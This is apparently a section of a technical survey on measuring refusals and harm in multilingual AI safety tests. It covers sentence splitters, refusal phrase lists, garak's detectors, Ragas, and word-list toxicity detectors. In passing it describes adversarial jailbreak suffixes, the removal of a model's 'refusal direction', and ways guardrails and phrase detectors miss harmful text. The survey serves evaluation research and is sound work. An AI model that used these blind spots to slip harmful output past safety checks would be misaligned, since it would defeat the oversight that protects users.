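In *Segment Any Text*, Frohmann, Sterner and colleagues (2024) developed a successor that processes subword tokens instead of characters, which makes it about three times faster. It also works without the language being specified, so it can handle a response that mixes two languages. They further trained one version on text already divided into sentences, with its punctuation, capitals and spacing randomly changed.

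Both teams score splitters by F1, calculated here on sentence boundaries instead of words. Frohmann and colleagues report these scores out of 100:

| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy's multilingual model | 91.5 | about 0 | about 0 | 21.7 |
| PySBD, set to the right language | 69.6 | 86.9 | 76.1 | not supported |
| Where's the Point | 93.9 | 90.7 | 72.7 | 66.6 |
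| Segment any Text, with further training | 96.5 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 72.9 |

The Chinese and Japanese figures are averages over several collections, and scores are much higher on tidy text than on untidy text. PySBD scored 98.9 for Chinese and 97.9 for Japanese on carefully annotated text, but 69.0 and 43.4 on a noisier collection of subtitles and news. Chatbots usually punctuate their answers properly, so a rule-based splitter with the correct language setting may be good enough for Chinese and Japanese responses.

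Scores on the same noisy collection also depend heavily on the measure. Sadvilkar and Neumann report an accuracy of 96.5% for PySBD on its Japanese sentences, more than twice the F1 score. A program that never splits anything, for example, would score well on a test that supplies one sentence at a time but lose marks under F1 on running text.

Thai remains difficult even for the learned splitters. Segment any Text scored 71.2 on the carefully annotated Thai text, slightly below its score on the noisier collection. Minixhofer and colleagues' program averaged 68.7 over three collections, compared with 60.9 for the splitter in PyThaiNLP, a toolkit made for Thai. Part of the problem may be that the collections define Thai sentences differently. When Minixhofer and colleagues adapted their program's use of punctuation cues to one collection, its score on another fell from 67.9 to 51.8.

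Text can lack punctuation even in a language that has a full stop, such as Arabic. *Arabic Sentence Segmentation Across Genres and Punctuation Conditions* (2026) introduces a corpus that includes unpunctuated and inconsistently punctuated Arabic. Frohmann and colleagues report an average score of 80.7 for Arabic with their best general model.

A tester could also use a language model to split text into sentences. Frohmann and colleagues tried this with two models from 2024. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 95.2 for English and 66.0 for Thai, while Cohere's Command R scored 84.6 and 10.6. Current models may well do better. Command R also refused to process some passages, particularly song lyrics, and the team left those out of its scores. In a safety test, a model might likewise refuse to split the harmful responses that the tester wants to measure.

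### How missed boundaries change a safety score

Suppose a Chinese response has five sentences and a classifier, run on each one, returns harm scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.04. Only the third sentence is harmful. If an English splitter leaves the response in one piece, the classifier sees the harmful sentence surrounded by harmless text and might return 0.35 for the whole. What happens next depends on how the tool combines the scores:

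| Rule | Five sentences | One unsplit block |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the response if any piece scores at least 0.5 | flagged | not flagged |
| Average the scores | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Drop pieces that lack a recognised end mark, then average | 0.21 | no score |

The first rule misses the harmful sentence. If 10 of 100 responses are like this one and the rest are harmless, the harm rate falls from 10% to 0%. Averaging has the opposite effect and makes the response look more harmful than it did when split. Under the last rule, the response disappears, and its effect on the harm rate depends on whether the tool counts a missing score as zero or leaves it out. (The five-sentence figure for this rule assumes that the tool recognises 。.)

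If a tool flags a response when any piece of it is classified as harmful, the chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of pieces. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another. A harmless response then has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, chance of a false alarm if it is split into 20 sentences, but a 1% chance if it is left as a single block. If the tool cuts a Thai response of the same length at every space and produces 40 pieces, the chance is 33%. A tester could therefore report different harm rates for three languages split in these three ways, even if the model said nothing harmful in any of them. In practice the errors would not be independent, and the classifier might treat fragments or long blocks differently from sentences, so the real differences could be smaller or larger.

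A guardrail, a program that checks a model's output before the user sees it, may check each sentence as the model finishes it. With an English splitter, such a guardrail could release an English answer sentence by sentence but would have to hold a Chinese answer until the end. If the developer sets a maximum length to avoid the delay, the guardrail may cut a harmful instruction in two and check each half separately. A long unsplit block can also exceed the classifier's input limit.

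Minixhofer and colleagues measured how leaving text unsplit affects translation quality. They joined ten sentences into a paragraph and translated it with models trained on single sentences. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Thai-to-English translation scored 27.1 with the correct sentence boundaries and 4.4 without any splitting. Chinese fell from 48.4 to 27.4, and German only from 37.5 to 31.8. In a German example, the unsplit translation left out much of the later text. A safety tool that translates responses before scoring them could lose a harmful passage in this way. This is a risk for garak too, because its translation step detects sentences only in English.

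For Thai, having boundaries at all mattered more than placing them accurately. Cutting the text into ten blocks of equal length brought the score back to 21.4, almost as high as the 22.6 with the learned splitter, Where's the Point. The gap was larger for Chinese, where equal blocks scored 35.6 and the learned splitter 47.0.

### An answer without statements

Ragas is an open-source toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from documents. Its faithfulness metric breaks an answer into short factual statements and asks a language model whether the documents support each one. The score is the share of supported statements. In Ragas's example, an answer with one supported statement out of two gets 0.5. The evaluator in deepset's Haystack framework averages in the same way. If an answer produces no statements, the share is zero divided by zero, and Ragas returns NaN ("not a number").

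In 2024, Ragas split an answer into sentences before generating statements. On 11 May that year, the developer shahules786 opened a high-priority issue about fixing this splitting for multiple languages. Release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages, list a fix by the same developer.

About six weeks later, the user 13416157913 (2024) reported a failure on Chinese text in *Hello,calculate faithfulness Error*. The user ran Ragas 0.1.9 on a seven-step guide to repairing the lights on a station platform and got the message "No statements were generated from the answer." A support bot suggested adapting the metric's prompts to Chinese. The user followed its instructions and got the same message. The bot then pointed to the code that already chose a sentence splitter to match the language of the prompts.

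Nobody in the thread established the cause. The sentences in the answer end in 。, so a filter that kept only sentences ending in an English full stop would explain the message, even if the splitter worked perfectly. The user had also left the question and the source documents blank. Blank documents could explain a score of 0 but not the absence of statements, though the blank question may have prevented the model from generating them.

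Another metric in the same run, answer correctness, returned 0.236. Ragas' *Metrics*, the documentation of a later version, gives statement overlap a default weight of 0.75 and similarity in meaning a weight of 0.25. The user's log appears to show no matching statements. If so, a similarity of about 0.94 would produce this score. If faulty splitting caused the lack of matches, the tool reported a processing error as an ordinary low score, which users would have little reason to question.

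Refusals can also produce NaN, as the developers intended. In *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness*, aldrinjenson (2024) asked why questions outside the documents often had no score, and shahules786 replied that a refusal isn't unfaithful, so "it's not good to give it a score". The prompt that generates statements included an example in which the answer "Sorry, I can't provide answer to that question" yields an empty list. Withholding a score from refusals is sound for a metric that checks claims, since a refusal makes none.

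However, other users in the thread got NaN for answers that did contain claims. One captured the raw output and found that the model had added invented questions and answers after the requested statements. Another Ragas developer blamed most such cases on models that fail to produce the required data format. A NaN could therefore result from a refusal, badly formatted output or, if sentence splitting caused the Chinese failure, a missed sentence boundary.

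The log from 13416157913 shows that Ragas calculated the average with a function that ignores NaN values, so the average hides the difference. That run had only one answer, which left nothing to average, and Python printed a warning. A larger run with some valid scores would not trigger the warning. If a model gives 100 Chinese answers, of which 20 are refusals and the splitter loses another 30, the reported faithfulness describes only the remaining 50. A tester who took every NaN for a refusal would report a refusal rate of 50% instead of 20%.

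In later versions of Ragas, the function that selects a sentence splitter defaults to English and stops with an error if the requested language is unsupported. A tester who forgets to set the language therefore gets the English splitter without any warning. The function takes the same options as PySBD and probably relies on it, which would rule out Thai, Korean and Turkish.

By version 0.3, Ragas prompted the language model to analyse each sentence of the answer and break it into statements, so sentences no longer need a recognised end mark. However, according to Ragas' *Adapting Metrics to Target Language*, the prompts are still in English by default, and a language model translates their examples only when the tester asks for it.

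## Detecting refusals by matching phrases

Substring matching avoids most of the splitting errors described so far, because a program can find "I cannot" in a response without knowing where words and sentences end. But it finds only the phrases on the tester's list, which is often in English.

The method spread after Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in 2023. Their software searched for strings of characters that could be added to a harmful request to make a model comply. Such a search produces far more responses than people can read, so the team used a list of English refusal phrases to decide which attacks had succeeded.

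Later studies changed the details but still used English phrases. The list in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), a study of how to reduce unnecessary refusals, includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I am unable to". *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) converts each response to lowercase and checks only its opening. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites Zou's team and uses openings such as "I'm sorry, but" to steer a model towards or away from refusing as it writes.

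### garak's phrase detectors

garak has two detectors that look for refusal phrases. MitigationBypass uses phrases from messages in which OpenAI's ChatGPT declined a request. They come from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that the developers of the Vicuna models used for training. Vicuna came out in March 2023, so the phrases reflect how one chatbot refused in its first few months. If the detector finds none of them, it returns 1.0, a hit.

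The Prefixes detector instead returns a hit if the response starts with a common refusal or failure phrase, which would suit a test for unnecessary refusals.

Both detectors are tagged "en", for English, and their English phrases don't match Japanese text. A reply written entirely in Japanese therefore gets 1.0 from MitigationBypass and 0.0 from Prefixes, whether it refuses or complies. A model that replied only in Japanese would fail every prompt under MitigationBypass and pass every prompt under Prefixes.

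*garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, warns that keyword detectors catch only known problems. Its examples are phrases that show a *successful* attack, such as "Developer Mode". A detector that looks for those phrases treats unfamiliar wording as safe and tends to report too few failures, while MitigationBypass treats it as a vulnerability and tends to report too many.

### Responses in another language

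A list of English refusal phrases misses every refusal written entirely in Japanese or Thai, but models don't always answer in the language of the prompt. Vij and colleagues found that one of the two models they tested answered 50% of Cantonese prompts fully in English, and the other answered 3% that way. For Farsi prompts, one model answered in English 35% of the time, and the other always answered in Farsi, sometimes with other languages mixed in. In one Japanese test, 62% of the outputs were in English.

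This can make models that refuse equally often appear to have different refusal rates. Suppose the two models each refuse half of the Cantonese prompts, whatever language they answer in, and an English list catches 90% of the English refusals and no others. The measured refusal rate is then 22.5% for the model that answers in English half the time and about 1.4% for the other. A tester would wrongly conclude that the first model is far more cautious.

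English lists can also mislabel answers as refusals in languages that share a word with English. The list in *No for Some, Yes for Others* includes "no" followed by a comma as an opening, so this test would label the Spanish answer *No, no hace falta receta* ("No, you don't need a prescription") a refusal.

### Changing word forms

Translating the list is the obvious remedy, but a translated phrase usually covers one form of a verb that has many. In Turkish, a common way to say "help" is *yardımcı olmak*, literally "to be a helper", and the ending of the verb changes with the person and tense:

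| Turkish | English |
|---|---|
| yardımcı olamam | I cannot help |
| yardımcı olamıyorum | I am unable to help |
| yardımcı olamayız | we cannot help |
| yardımcı olamayacağım | I will not be able to help |

If the list contains only *yardımcı olamam*, it matches the first form and misses the others. A developer who knows Turkish could shorten the entry to *yardımcı olam*, which matches all four. But the shorter entry also matches *yardımcı olamaz*, "it cannot help", which a compliant answer might use to explain that antibiotics won't cure a virus. It still misses *yardım edemem*, which means "I cannot help" but uses a different verb.

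In other languages, the phrase can also change with the speaker's gender or the level of formality. A Hindi speaker says *nahīṃ kar saktā* ("cannot do") if male and *nahīṃ kar saktī* if female, and a chatbot may use either. Korean verb endings change with politeness, so "cannot" may appear as 수 없습니다 in a formal reply and 수 없어요 in a less formal one. French has a formal and an informal "you", and one of the French refusals in Vij and colleagues' report begins *Je ne peux pas te donner* ("I cannot give you"), with the informal *te*. An entry with the formal *vous* would not match it, but the shorter *je ne peux pas* would.

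Chinese verbs don't change their endings, and 我无法 ("I am unable to") stays the same in every tense. A list of Chinese phrases can therefore work about as well in Chinese as an English list does in English.

### Negation at the end of the verb

English puts "not" near the start of a typical refusal. Turkish, Japanese and Korean put the verb last and mark the negation in or after it, so an offer of help and a refusal can be identical until almost the end:

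| | English | Turkish | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | I can help with that. | Bu konuda yardımcı olabilirim. | その件はお手伝いできます。 | 그 일은 도와드릴 수 있습니다. |
| Refusal | I cannot help with that. | Bu konuda yardımcı olamam. | その件はお手伝いできません。 | 그 일은 도와드릴 수 없습니다. |
| Shared opening | I can | Bu konuda yardımcı ola | その件はお手伝いできま | 그 일은 도와드릴 수 |
| Code points before the difference | 5 of 24 | 22 of 26 | 11 of 14 | 12 of 17 |

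(The last row counts code points in the refusal, including spaces and the end mark.)

A developer who shortens an entry to cover more forms can easily cut off the negation. In Turkish, *yardımcı ola* matches both "I can help" and "I cannot help", as do お手伝いでき in Japanese and 도와드릴 수 in Korean. Chatbots often end a helpful answer with an offer of further help, so a list with one of these entries could label many compliant answers as refusals. The developer can avoid this in Turkish by keeping at least one more letter, but needs to know which letter to keep.

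A test on opening words has the opposite problem. An English detector can recognise a refusal from the two words "I cannot", but the four-word Turkish refusal shares its first three words with the offer, so only the fourth word distinguishes them.

Many refusals begin with an apology, so a test that checks a response's opening words can detect some of them. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the first tokens that distinguish refusals from other responses. For Korean, they found 죄, the first syllable of 죄송합니다 ("I'm sorry"), in two of three models. For Japanese, they found the start of the apology 申し訳 in two models, but also 私は ("I"), which can begin almost any statement about the speaker. The Korean token is ambiguous too, because 죄 alone means "crime" and could begin an answer about the law.

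### Indirect refusals

Some responses decline a request without using any phrase that means "I cannot". The joint exercise found evidence of such refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, and the evidence is strongest for Farsi. Vij and colleagues report that English refusals began with "I cannot do ...", while in Farsi the refusal came later, after an explanation. A test that checks only the opening words would miss these Farsi refusals, but a search of the whole response could find the refusal phrase.

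In many other Farsi cases, the reply contained no refusal phrase. Asked about creating malware, one model replied in English that this was unethical and offered information on ethical software development. Its Farsi reply gave only general information on software development and didn't mention malware. No list of refusal phrases would detect that the Farsi reply left the request unanswered. The Farsi findings come from a single evaluator, who noted that they need cross-checking.

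Some refusals in French were direct, while others gave a warning followed by harmless general information. One reply, for example, called tax fraud a serious crime and said there was no legal way to escape its consequences. The Korean example, a question about whether trademark law favours large companies, is weaker because the English reply doesn't refuse either. The report states the pattern for Japanese but gives no example. The Cantonese evaluator described implicit refusals that offered a harmless alternative or advised the user not to go ahead.

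Some polite formulas, such as the Japanese ending *-kanemasu* ("find it hard to"), are regular enough for developers to add to a list. But the grammatical negative, *-kanemasen*, means "could well", so 爆発しかねません means that something could well explode. If a developer shortens the entry to かね to cover more forms, it will also match this warning, which might appear in a dangerous answer about chemicals. Words for "difficult", which Japanese and Korean speakers also use to decline, are even riskier because ordinary answers contain them.

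Adding phrases to the list cannot settle which responses should count as refusals. Korean reviewers often disagreed about replies that neither declined the request nor addressed the ethical problem, and a reviewer sometimes judged the same reply differently on a second reading.

### Characters that fail to match

A correct list of refusal phrases in the right language can still fail because of how software stores a character. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice about people described as American or North Korean, such as whether to offer them housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and it sometimes wrote "can’t" with a curly apostrophe, which didn't match the straight one in the search pattern.

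That one character hid 20 of 91 refusals, all of them to prompts about North Koreans:

| | North Korean prompts refused | American prompts refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight apostrophes only | 38 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.15 |
| Both kinds of apostrophe | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

If the team had not noticed, their filter would have made a large difference in treatment look small. A similar error could distort a comparison between languages if a model uses curly apostrophes more often in one of them.

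Unicode normalisation solves only some of these problems. Its common form NFC combines a letter and its marks into one code point where Unicode provides one. NFKC also replaces variants such as the wide Latin letters that some Japanese text uses. The table shows whether a listed phrase matches the response after a program applies the same steps to both:

| In the response | On the list | Lowercase only | Lowercase and NFC | Lowercase and NFKC |
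|---|---|---|---|---|
| can’t | can't | no | no | no |
| ＡＩとして ("as an AI", wide letters) | AIとして | no | no | yes |
| 죄송합니다 ("I'm sorry"), stored as separate letters | 죄송합니다, stored as syllables | no | yes | yes |
| İsteğinizi ("your request") | isteğinizi | no | no | no |
| 無法回答 ("unable to answer", traditional characters) | 无法回答 (simplified characters) | no | no | no |
| माफ कीजिए ("sorry", without a dot under फ) | माफ़ कीजिए (with the dot) | no | no | no |

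The Chinese and Hindi rows involve different spellings, which normalisation doesn't change. A developer has to list both versions or convert one to the other. Curly apostrophes also have to be replaced separately, because Unicode doesn't define them as variants of the straight one.

Python lowercases both Turkish versions of the letter *i* incorrectly. It converts *İ*, the capital of dotted *i*, to an ordinary *i* plus a combining dot, so *İsteğinizi* at the start of a sentence doesn't match *isteğinizi* on the list. It also converts *I* to *i* instead of the dotless *ı*, so *YARDIMCI OLAMAM* becomes *yardimci olamam* and doesn't match *yardımcı olamam*.

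A program can use Turkish rules to lowercase a response, but the response must first be identified as Turkish. Applied to English, the same rules turn "I cannot" into "ı cannot", so matching against a list of English phrases would miss the refusal. If a model sometimes answers Turkish prompts in English, the tester would have to check the language of each response as well as the prompt.

### How multilingual studies score refusals

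Several recent multilingual studies have avoided phrase lists for their main results. Wang and colleagues tested models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. They translated the non-English responses into English and used WildGuard, a trained classifier, to label refusals. On this measure, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean. Japanese or Korean phrases missing from a list can't explain that gap, although translation or classification errors could contribute.

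The study does use short lists of first tokens at an earlier stage. Its main aim was to find a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity whose removal stops the model from refusing. For each prompt, the researchers calculated a refusal score:

refusal score = log(*p*) − log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the total probability that the response starts with one of the listed tokens. The score is positive only if *p* exceeds one half. The team discarded harmful prompts with negative scores and used the fall in the score to help choose the direction. A list that lacks a common opening could therefore distort which prompts and directions the team selected, but it would not directly mislabel the responses used to calculate the compliance rates.

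*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) relies on phrase lists, with separate vocabularies for 12 South Asian languages and some normalisation of spelling. In part of the benchmark, models answer freely, and a jailbreak counts as successful if the response contains no refusal phrase. By this rule, jailbreak success rates for the 12 models were between 93% and 100%. However, the underlying tasks were harmless. The researchers had wrapped Wikipedia text in instructions typical of jailbreaks, so a model that simply completed the task counted as jailbroken.

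The same benchmark has 60 openly harmful requests that call for free-text answers. Depending on the model, 12% to 21% of the responses to these lacked a refusal phrase. For eight of the 12 models, the software found no "leakage", meaning none of the responses contained a planted marker or a word from a list of unsafe terms. Some of these models' responses without a refusal phrase may have been indirect refusals that the phrase lists missed, and some may have been harmful answers that used none of the words the software looked for.

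Model judges don't need phrase lists, but they still need a definition of refusal. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked models to rewrite hate speech politely in six languages, including Chinese and Korean. Microsoft's Phi-4 labelled the results, and people checked a subset. The researchers counted unnecessary moral advice as a refusal even when the model completed the rewrite. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) uses a Claude model as its main judge, with the original English request as a reference.

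*HealMed* (2026) measures refusals of medical questions in nine languages. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) also uses nine languages, to test a request from a woman who wants help apologising to a controlling partner. Two models coded each reply, and researchers resolved disagreements between them. The coding focused on what the reply did, because many replies criticised the partner's behaviour and then wrote the apology anyway.

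These definitions would treat an evasive answer, like the Farsi reply about software development, differently:

| Study | What counts as a refusal | Would an evasive but harmless answer count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, free answers | a listed refusal phrase appears | no |
| *HealMed* | the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information | no |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | the response declines, deflects or gives a safety warning instead | yes |
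| Chang and colleagues | the model writes no letter that gives in to the partner | yes |

The narrow definition of refusal may partly explain the low refusal rates in *HealMed*, where the highest was 2%, for GPT-4o in Zulu. In languages whose speakers prefer indirect refusals, the choice of definition could change the measured refusal rate even if every judge followed its instructions perfectly.

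### Agreement with human readers

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). κ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Phrase matching does fairly well in English. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares phrase matching and WildGuard with human labels on responses to XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Three authors labelled the responses. Phrase matching agreed with their consensus on 90.0% of responses (κ = 0.80), and WildGuard agreed with it on 96.3% (κ = 0.93). The comparison excludes responses on which the three disagreed, so accuracy on the full set may be lower.

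Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a pooled κ of 0.68 for their 12 languages, based on 50 responses per language. The English κ comes from different prompts, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much accuracy falls outside English. The pooled figure also doesn't show whether the lists work equally well in all 12 languages. The researchers put the share of refusal errors at 4%, which would be 24 of the 600 responses. If all 24 were in one language, the detector would be wrong on almost half of that language's responses, but the pooled error rate would still be 4%.

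The audit also drew on harmless tasks, where refusals were rare and short and followed a template. It therefore provides little evidence about indirect refusals of harmful requests, which are probably the hardest for a phrase list to detect.

Checking each language separately is feasible. Chang and colleagues compared model coders with native speakers, who coded 542 replies, about 60 per language. Agreement on what each reply did ranged from κ = 0.77 in French to 0.97 in Arabic and Hindi. Researchers could test a phrase list in the same way.

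### The case for phrase lists

Phrase lists take little compute and always give the same label to the same text, though that label may be wrong every time. Their faults are usually easier to locate than those of a trained classifier or model judge. Kashif and colleagues, for example, could trace a changed ratio to a single apostrophe by comparing the search pattern with the responses. But anyone checking a result needs to know the normalisation steps as well as the list.

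Defenders of phrase matching also argue that models refuse in predictable, templated language. This can be close to true for a single model in English. Kashif and colleagues checked all 67 responses that their filter had removed from the first of their two sets and confirmed that 63 were refusals. Every response that began with a listed phrase was a refusal. A match with an English list is therefore fairly reliable evidence of refusal, especially at the start of a response, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence of compliance.

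Refusal templates can also differ between models. The phrases in MitigationBypass come from ChatGPT, so they may catch most of ChatGPT's refusals but miss many from a model that words its refusals differently. Applying the same correction to every model's refusal rate would not fix this, because the list would miss a different share of each model's refusals.

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, which shares its first author with the universal-direction study, makes a more limited case for phrase matching. It reports a minor gap between phrase matching and human labels on harmful prompts, so it uses WildGuard for its main safety results and keeps phrase matching for efficiency and for tracking changes in refusal. Tracking changes this way is reasonable when the model and language stay the same, because a phrase list that misses a steady share of refusals can still show whether refusals become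 more common. But if new training makes the model refuse more politely, the measured rate may fall even though the model refuses just as often.

A tester can also use a phrase list as a first stage, accepting its matches and sending the other responses to a slower method. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) searches for phrases such as "I cannot" and then uses a model judge to find refusals that the search missed. If the phrases are in English and the responses are in Turkish or Korean, nearly all responses would go to the judge, so the search would save little work. The refusal rate would then depend on how accurately the judge classifies text in those languages.

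## Detecting harmful text with word lists

Testers can also measure harm with a tool that searches each response for listed insults, slurs and obscenities, and labels the response toxic if it finds one. Most entries are single words, which appear inside other words far more often than refusal phrases do. The choice between boundary and substring matching therefore tends to affect harm rates more than refusal rates.

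### Whole words or any substring

These examples use mild insults:

| Entry | Text | Contains the insult? | Boundary matching | Substring matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 馬鹿 ("fool") | 馬鹿な質問 ("a foolish question") | yes | no match | match |
| *aptal* ("stupid") | *Sen aptalsın* ("You are stupid") | yes | no match | match |
| ばか ("fool") | 水ばかり飲む ("drinks only water") | no | no match | match |
| *mal* ("idiot", slang) | *Bu normal* ("This is normal") | no | no match | match |

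Half of these texts contain the insult, but boundary matching gives a harm rate of 0% and substring matching gives 100%. In the first row, Python finds no word edge between 馬鹿 and な, the ending that turns the noun into an adjective. Boundary matching misses the Turkish *aptal* for the same reason when it is followed by the ending *-sın* ("you are").

As a compromise, a developer can require a word boundary only before the entry. In Turkish, *aptal* then matches *aptalsın*, and *mal* no longer matches *normal* but still matches *malzeme* ("material"). This does little for Japanese, where an insult in the middle of a sentence usually has no detectable boundary on either side.

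Some false alarms occur even when a tool identifies word boundaries correctly. *Mal* is also the Turkish word for "goods", so boundary matching still flags *mal ve hizmetler* ("goods and services"). In Chinese, 傻瓜 means "fool", but 傻瓜相机, literally "fool camera", is a point-and-shoot camera. Even if a segmenter correctly divides this into 傻瓜 and 相机 ("camera"), the tool still matches 傻瓜.

### Lists for 200 languages

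The largest set of lists comes from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a report on Meta's project to translate between about 200 languages. The team wanted to detect when its system added an insult that wasn't in the original. Trained classifiers covered only a few languages, so the team had translators compile a list for every language, mostly by translating an English one. The lists contain profanities, common insults, hate speech, pornographic terms and some words for body parts.

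Translators could add any number of commonly used inflected forms. The lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a median of 143. The Polish list has 2,004 entries and the Czech list 2,534, but they don't necessarily cover more insults than shorter lists, because nouns and adjectives in both languages can take many endings.

The detector lowercases the text and matches a list entry only between spaces or at the start or end of a line. For Assamese, Burmese, Odia, Korean and Chinese, where the team judged that spaces were not enough, the detector first splits both the list and the text into subword tokens with SentencePiece, a program that learns common character sequences from a large body of text.

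Matching on tokens works only if SentencePiece cuts the text where the insult begins and ends. Suppose it divides 你是傻瓜 ("you are a fool") into 你, 是傻 and 瓜. The entry 傻瓜 is then split across two tokens, and the detector misses it. In languages with little training text, SentencePiece may instead split the text almost into single characters. Searching for a run of these is nearly the same as substring matching, so it would bring back false alarms like ばか in ばかり.

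Japanese, Thai, Lao and Khmer are not among the five languages, although they are also written without spaces between words. If the detector applied the ordinary rule to them, it could find an insult only where the writer had put a space or line break on each side of it.

To test the lists, the team took English comments that people had labelled for toxicity and translated them with its own system. About 13.8% of the comments were toxic. The last column averages the languages into which the system translated reasonably well:

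| | English | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged (sensitivity) | 71.4% | 63.6% | 22.8% |
| Harmless comments flagged | 6.6% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| Flagged comments that were toxic (precision) | 62.8% | 59.6% | 56.0% |

At these rates, the detector flags about 16% of the comments in English (0.138 × 71.4% + 0.862 × 6.6%) and about 5% of the same comments in the average language. A tester who compared the two percentages would conclude that the English text was three times as toxic.

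Some of that gap may be real, because machine translation can soften or drop an insult, leaving the detector nothing to find. But *No Language Left Behind* also attributes part of the gap to word splitting. It reports the lowest scores for Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Telugu and Magahi, and suggests that its detector doesn't always split their scripts adequately. All five languages put spaces between words, but their scripts use combining marks.

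The team warns against assuming that the lists are suitable for moderating content or suppressing toxic machine-written text. It designed them for comparing a translation with its source, where a listed word that appears in only one of the two texts is a useful warning. A safety test has no source text to compare with the response.

### Toxicity added by translation

Meta released the detector as ETOX. According to its documentation, *Tool to compute toxicity in speech (ASR-ETOX) and text (ETOX)*, a user names the language and supplies the text, and the tool counts and prints the listed words it finds. A reviewer can see which word caused a label. But the user has to name the language of the response, which may differ from that of the prompt.

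The most detailed audit of this method is *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022). The researchers translated 472,991 English sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. The sentences were built from templates and nearly 600 descriptions of people, and none contained an entry from the English list. Any detection in the translations was therefore either toxicity that the translation had added or a false alarm.

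The detector flagged an average of 0.36% of the translations, and less than 1% in all but 13 languages. Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin each exceeded 2%. The researchers had removed languages with rates above 5%, having found that such rates came from malformed lists. The rates had no discernible correlation with translation quality (*r* = −0.06). Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that differences between languages may partly reflect how sensitive each list is.

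Nonsense words produced the highest rate, 3.0%, followed by terms for sexual orientation at 1.5%. The larger of the two translation models often produced toxic translations of one nonsense word, *doff*, which resembles the South African slang word *dof* ("stupid").

The team also estimated how much each translated word depended on the English sentence rather than on the words the system had already written. Among words that translated a description of a person, 45.6% of the toxic ones depended on the English for more than 40% of their score, compared with 54.8% of the others. The researchers take this to mean that some insults were mistranslations and others had no counterpart in the English. The difference is modest, and they don't recommend the measure as a detector.

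They also trained smaller systems after removing sentence pairs in which one side contained more listed words than the other. Detections fell from 3,697 to 70 in Kinyarwanda and from 2,320 to 247 in Spanish, with little change in translation quality. But they used the same lists to filter the training data and to count detections, so the drop doesn't measure any change in insults missing from the lists.

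### The languages the study dropped

The researchers started with 200 languages and excluded 36. They excluded 27 of these because splitting the text at non-word characters did not separate the words, and SentencePiece did not solve the problem. Only five of the 27 (Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Shan and Thai) are normally written without spaces between words. The others include Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Nepali and Sinhala, which do use spaces.

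Costa-jussà and colleagues don't give the underlying cause. A plausible explanation is that the detector used Python's `\w` or something similar, which doesn't match combining marks and so cuts Hindi words into pieces. The choice of languages supports this inference. They kept Urdu, which is closely related to Hindi but uses the Arabic script, where everyday text rarely marks short vowels. They also kept Kashmiri in the Arabic script but dropped another version, presumably the one in the Hindi script. They kept Chinese, which is written without spaces, so a lack of spaces alone can't have been the reason for dropping a language.

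The explanation doesn't fit every case. The study dropped Santali, whose usual alphabet has no combining marks, and kept Dzongkha, which writes its vowels with them. The team may have excluded some languages because they broadly resembled others, without checking each one.

The results also exclude Japanese and Korean, so the study doesn't show how well the lists work in those languages. Their translations, like those in Hungarian, Cantonese and three other languages, contained unknown characters or untranslated English that interfered with the analysis linking each translated word to its source. The other two excluded languages, Pangasinan and Igbo, had lists with too many words that are toxic only in some contexts.

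### What native speakers found

For eight target languages, a native speaker checked every detection and a sample of the unflagged translations. These reviewers were some of the researchers or their colleagues (Costa-jussà et al., 2023 version).

| | Sentences flagged | Judged false | Unflagged sentences checked | Contained a missed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 271 | 0 |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 279 | 0 |
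| French | 898 | 1 (0.1%) | 276 | 8 (2.9%) |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 (0.9%) | 279 | 7 (2.5%) |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 (5.9%) | 255 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 (35.8%) | 273 | 0 |
| Chinese, simplified characters | 49 | 29 (59.2%) | 280 | 0 |
| Chinese, traditional characters | 0 | none to check | 280 | 2 (0.7%) |

False alarms led the detector to rank Persian and French in the wrong order. It flagged 1,192 sentences in Persian and 898 in French, but reviewers confirmed only 765 of the Persian sentences, compared with 897 of the French ones.

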